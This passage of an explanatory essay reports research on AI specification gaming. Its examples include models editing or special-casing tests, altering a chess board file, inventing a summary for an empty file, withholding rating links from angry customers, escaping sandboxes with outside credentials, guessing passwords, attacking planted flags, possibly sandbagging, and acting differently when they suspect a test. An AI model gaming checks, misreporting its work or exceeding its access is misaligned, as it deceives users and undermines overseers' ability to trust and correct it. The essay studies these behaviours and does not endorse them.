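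Hiding the tests also reduced cheating almost to zero, since a model cannot fit its code to a wrong answer it has not seen. But without the tests to guide them, models solved fewer of the original tasks. Letting models read the tests but not edit them restored performance on those tasks. This mainly stopped models such as Opus 4.1 that cheated by editing the tests, because a model that can read a test can still write a special case for it.

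### Chess, sales and customer ratings

In a 2025 study by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, the reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 sometimes altered the file that stored the board position to beat a strong chess program, although nobody had suggested it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried this only after the researchers told them that normal play would not win.

How models behave in one chess game is weak evidence of how they behave in other work, so Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested them in eight settings, five of which did not involve writing code. In one, a model acting as a salesperson can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. In another, a model must summarise several articles, one of which is an empty file, and a scoring program checks only that every answer is present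 and correctly formatted. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program and invented a summary for the empty file.

The customer-service setting is most like the railway fine. The model must send each customer a link to rate the conversation. If it leaves the link out for angry customers, their bad ratings never enter the average, just as cancelled trains never enter the punctuality figure. The researchers take the share of angry customers who get no link and subtract the share of friendly customers who get none. A model that omits the link for 50% of angry customers and 10% of friendly ones has a rate of 40%. They count a negative difference as zero, so chance alone can produce a slightly positive rate for a model that treats both groups alike.

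Every model tested gamed the task at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least. On the impossible coding tasks, however, Sonnet 3.7 cheated more than its successors, and Opus 4.1 cheated almost as often as GPT-5. How models rank on honesty therefore depends on the tasks.

All six models with adjustable reasoning effort gamed their tasks more at high effort than at low effort, although for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Forbidding the particular trick or letting the model give up reduced gaming a good deal but did not eliminate it.

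### Whether the rates are falling

Most of the models in these independent tests came out in 2025. The newest figures come largely from the companies that make the models, and most of those figures show a fall in gaming.

*Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, compares how often that model and the earlier Opus 4.6 cheated on impossible coding problems. Mythos Preview cheated less, and an instruction not to cheat reduced its rate by almost half. All four reported rates are multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 runs each. In that case, the gap between 45% and 37.5% would be only three runs.

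Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

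OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar test, which OpenAI designed after its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model breaks into a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag, and placed a second flag in the equipment that ran the test. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the equipment in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs. Another test measured how often the model looked for a way around a warning or an access restriction during office work.

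| What the test counted | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on impossible coding problems | Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| The same, with an instruction not to cheat | Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Mythos Preview: 20.0% |
| Using files or credentials from outside the sandbox | Mythos 5: 39% | Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |
| Attacking the planted flag | GPT-5.6 Sol: 55.4% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
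| Working around a warning | GPT-5.6 Sol: 64% | GPT-6 Astra: 19% |

Each row compares two models on the same test, but the rows can't be compared with each other. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the rate of gaming varies widely by test. In a large group of coding tasks during training, the model cheated and earned reward for it in about 0.06% of episodes, a lower rate than any earlier Claude model that Anthropic measured had. On new tasks that involved operating a desktop with mouse and keyboard, it gamed about 15%. When a login screen blocked the task and nobody had given it a password, it tried to guess one every time, as did every other Claude model in the comparison.

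The password guessing came to light because some training tasks had accidentally rewarded it. Anthropic then audited its computer-use environments and found that about half rewarded cheating or left an easy way to cheat. Its earlier checks had missed this partly because they used older models that could not find the loopholes. Testing for gaming with a weaker model than the one being trained will tend to underestimate it.

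The 0.06% also depends on an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, to spot the cheating. Zhong and colleagues tested such judges on runs they knew were cheats. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on puzzles but only 42% to 65% on real projects. In one case, the judge accepted Opus 4.1's claim that code it wrote to satisfy a wrong test was there to keep the software compatible with older versions. A judge that misses half the cheating halves the reported rate. The missed cases matter less when the same judge compares two models, unless the newer one is better at justifying its cheating.

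Some people who follow the field think the problem is growing. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design*, a blog post from August 2026, argues that reward hacking has become "substantially worse and more sophisticated with scale" and cites the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic has written that reducing it in training becomes harder as models advance. The problem could be growing even as the rates fall, because a rate doesn't measure how serious each cheat is. A model that edits a test file in half its runs may do less harm than one that breaks into another company's computers in one run out of a thousand.

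### Models that suspect a test

Astra's zero has attracted particular doubt. Transformer, a publication about AI, quoted someone working on monitoring at OpenAI who worried that Astra was deliberately underperforming on safety-related tasks. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When researchers told Astra to underperform without being noticed, it succeeded. This makes it harder to learn from Astra's reasoning why it held back on the flag test, but it doesn't show that Astra cheated there, since an attack would have been visible in its actions.

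OpenAI also cautions that a zero on two planted targets is limited evidence about other situations. A test can also miss rare cheating by chance. If a model cheated in 1% of runs, a test of 300 runs would find no cheating about 5% of the time.

A model may also behave differently because it thinks someone is testing it. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards, said they suspected this more often than any other recent Claude model. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic thinks this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. At the start of reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 wrote about a grader in most of the long coding tasks, although the instructions did not mention one. Anthropic does not think this usually led to cheating.

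Suppose a model suspects a test in 60% of runs and cheats in 3% of all runs. If it cheats in 1% of the runs where it is suspicious and 6% of the others, the total is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3%, and its rate in real use would be nearer 6%. If it cheats in 5% of the suspicious runs, perhaps because it thinks the exercise is about finding the loophole, and never in the others, the total is also 3%, but its rate in real use would be close to zero. Researchers would have to report the rates for suspicious and unsuspicious runs separately to tell these cases apart, which can be hard because a model may be suspicious without writing it down.

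### Whether to call it reward hacking

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects to calling any of this reward hacking, a term he uses only for gaming a reward during training. When a customer asks o3 to fix a program and it edits the tests instead, there is no reward to hack. The term also suggests a cause, when the cause may be unknown. o3 may have earned reward by cheating in training, or its training may have had no loopholes but made it so intent on results that it later cheated to get them.

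Closing every loophole in training would fix the problem if the first explanation is right, but not if the second is.

One reply is that companies have sometimes traced the behaviour to training, as Anthropic did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote special cases to pass tests. Byrnes accepted that this makes it more reasonable to blame reward hacking in training, but still thinks customers should not say that the model "reward-hacked" their program. Others proposed keeping "reward hacking" for training and using "specification gaming" for the behaviour wherever it occurs, as Palisade's researchers did in their chess study. A third reply is that many people already use both terms for gaming any kind of evaluation, and that a word for the behaviour is useful whether or not there is a reward.

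Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues call the behavior they measured "deployment-time specification gaming", which avoids the objection. They also offer some evidence about the cause. In four pairs of open models, the version with additional reinforcement learning gamed 32% to 170% more often than the earlier version. Part of the increase may reflect ability, because some of the earlier versions could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. The researchers also could not tell whether the models had cheated in training or had trained honestly and still become more inclined to cheat, so both of Byrnes's explanations remain possible.

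The term "specification gaming" does not always fit either. Byrnes gives the example of a model that deletes the tests after a user writes "Please debug this code. Don't cheat". That model disobeyed the request rather than finding a loophole in it. Likewise, some models in ImpossibleBench edit tests after being told not to. They game the score by breaking their instructions, like the student who copies a classmate's homework.

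The train operator is a simpler case, because the fine is the only rule in the example and the operator obeys it. Its motive is also clear, since each cancelled train leaves it £600 better off. A model earns nothing by passing a test for a customer, and o3 could identify its solution as not what the user wanted. This may be why clear instructions work better on models than they would on the operator. The operator would lose £600 a train by following a polite request to run late trains, while a stricter paragraph of instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate on puzzles from 92% to 1%. With the same wording, the rate was still 54% on real projects, so instructions alone are not enough.

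### From tests to everyday use

Researchers choose these tasks because they invite cheating. Many are impossible, and OpenAI picked the hardest hacking problems it had. To estimate how often models cheat in ordinary work, someone would also need to know how often people set tasks that cannot be done as described, which the tests do not measure. If a model cheats on 54% of impossible tasks, that cheating would affect 0.27% of all tasks if one in 200 is impossible, and 2.7% if one in 20 is. This calculation leaves out cheating on tasks that are merely difficult.

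Monitoring models during real work gives a better estimate of how often they game tasks. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored inside the company. A completion is a single response, and a long task can take hundreds. If a task takes 200 and the rate is 0.01%, about 2% of such tasks would include an incident. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and found roughly half as many serious flags as with Sol.

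Both companies watched their own staff, who know the models well and work mostly on software. They also relied on automatic monitors, which can miss cheating that looks like ordinary work. A customer who asks for a market report or a contract summary usually has no test to run, and might not notice if the model invented a figure to fill a gap.
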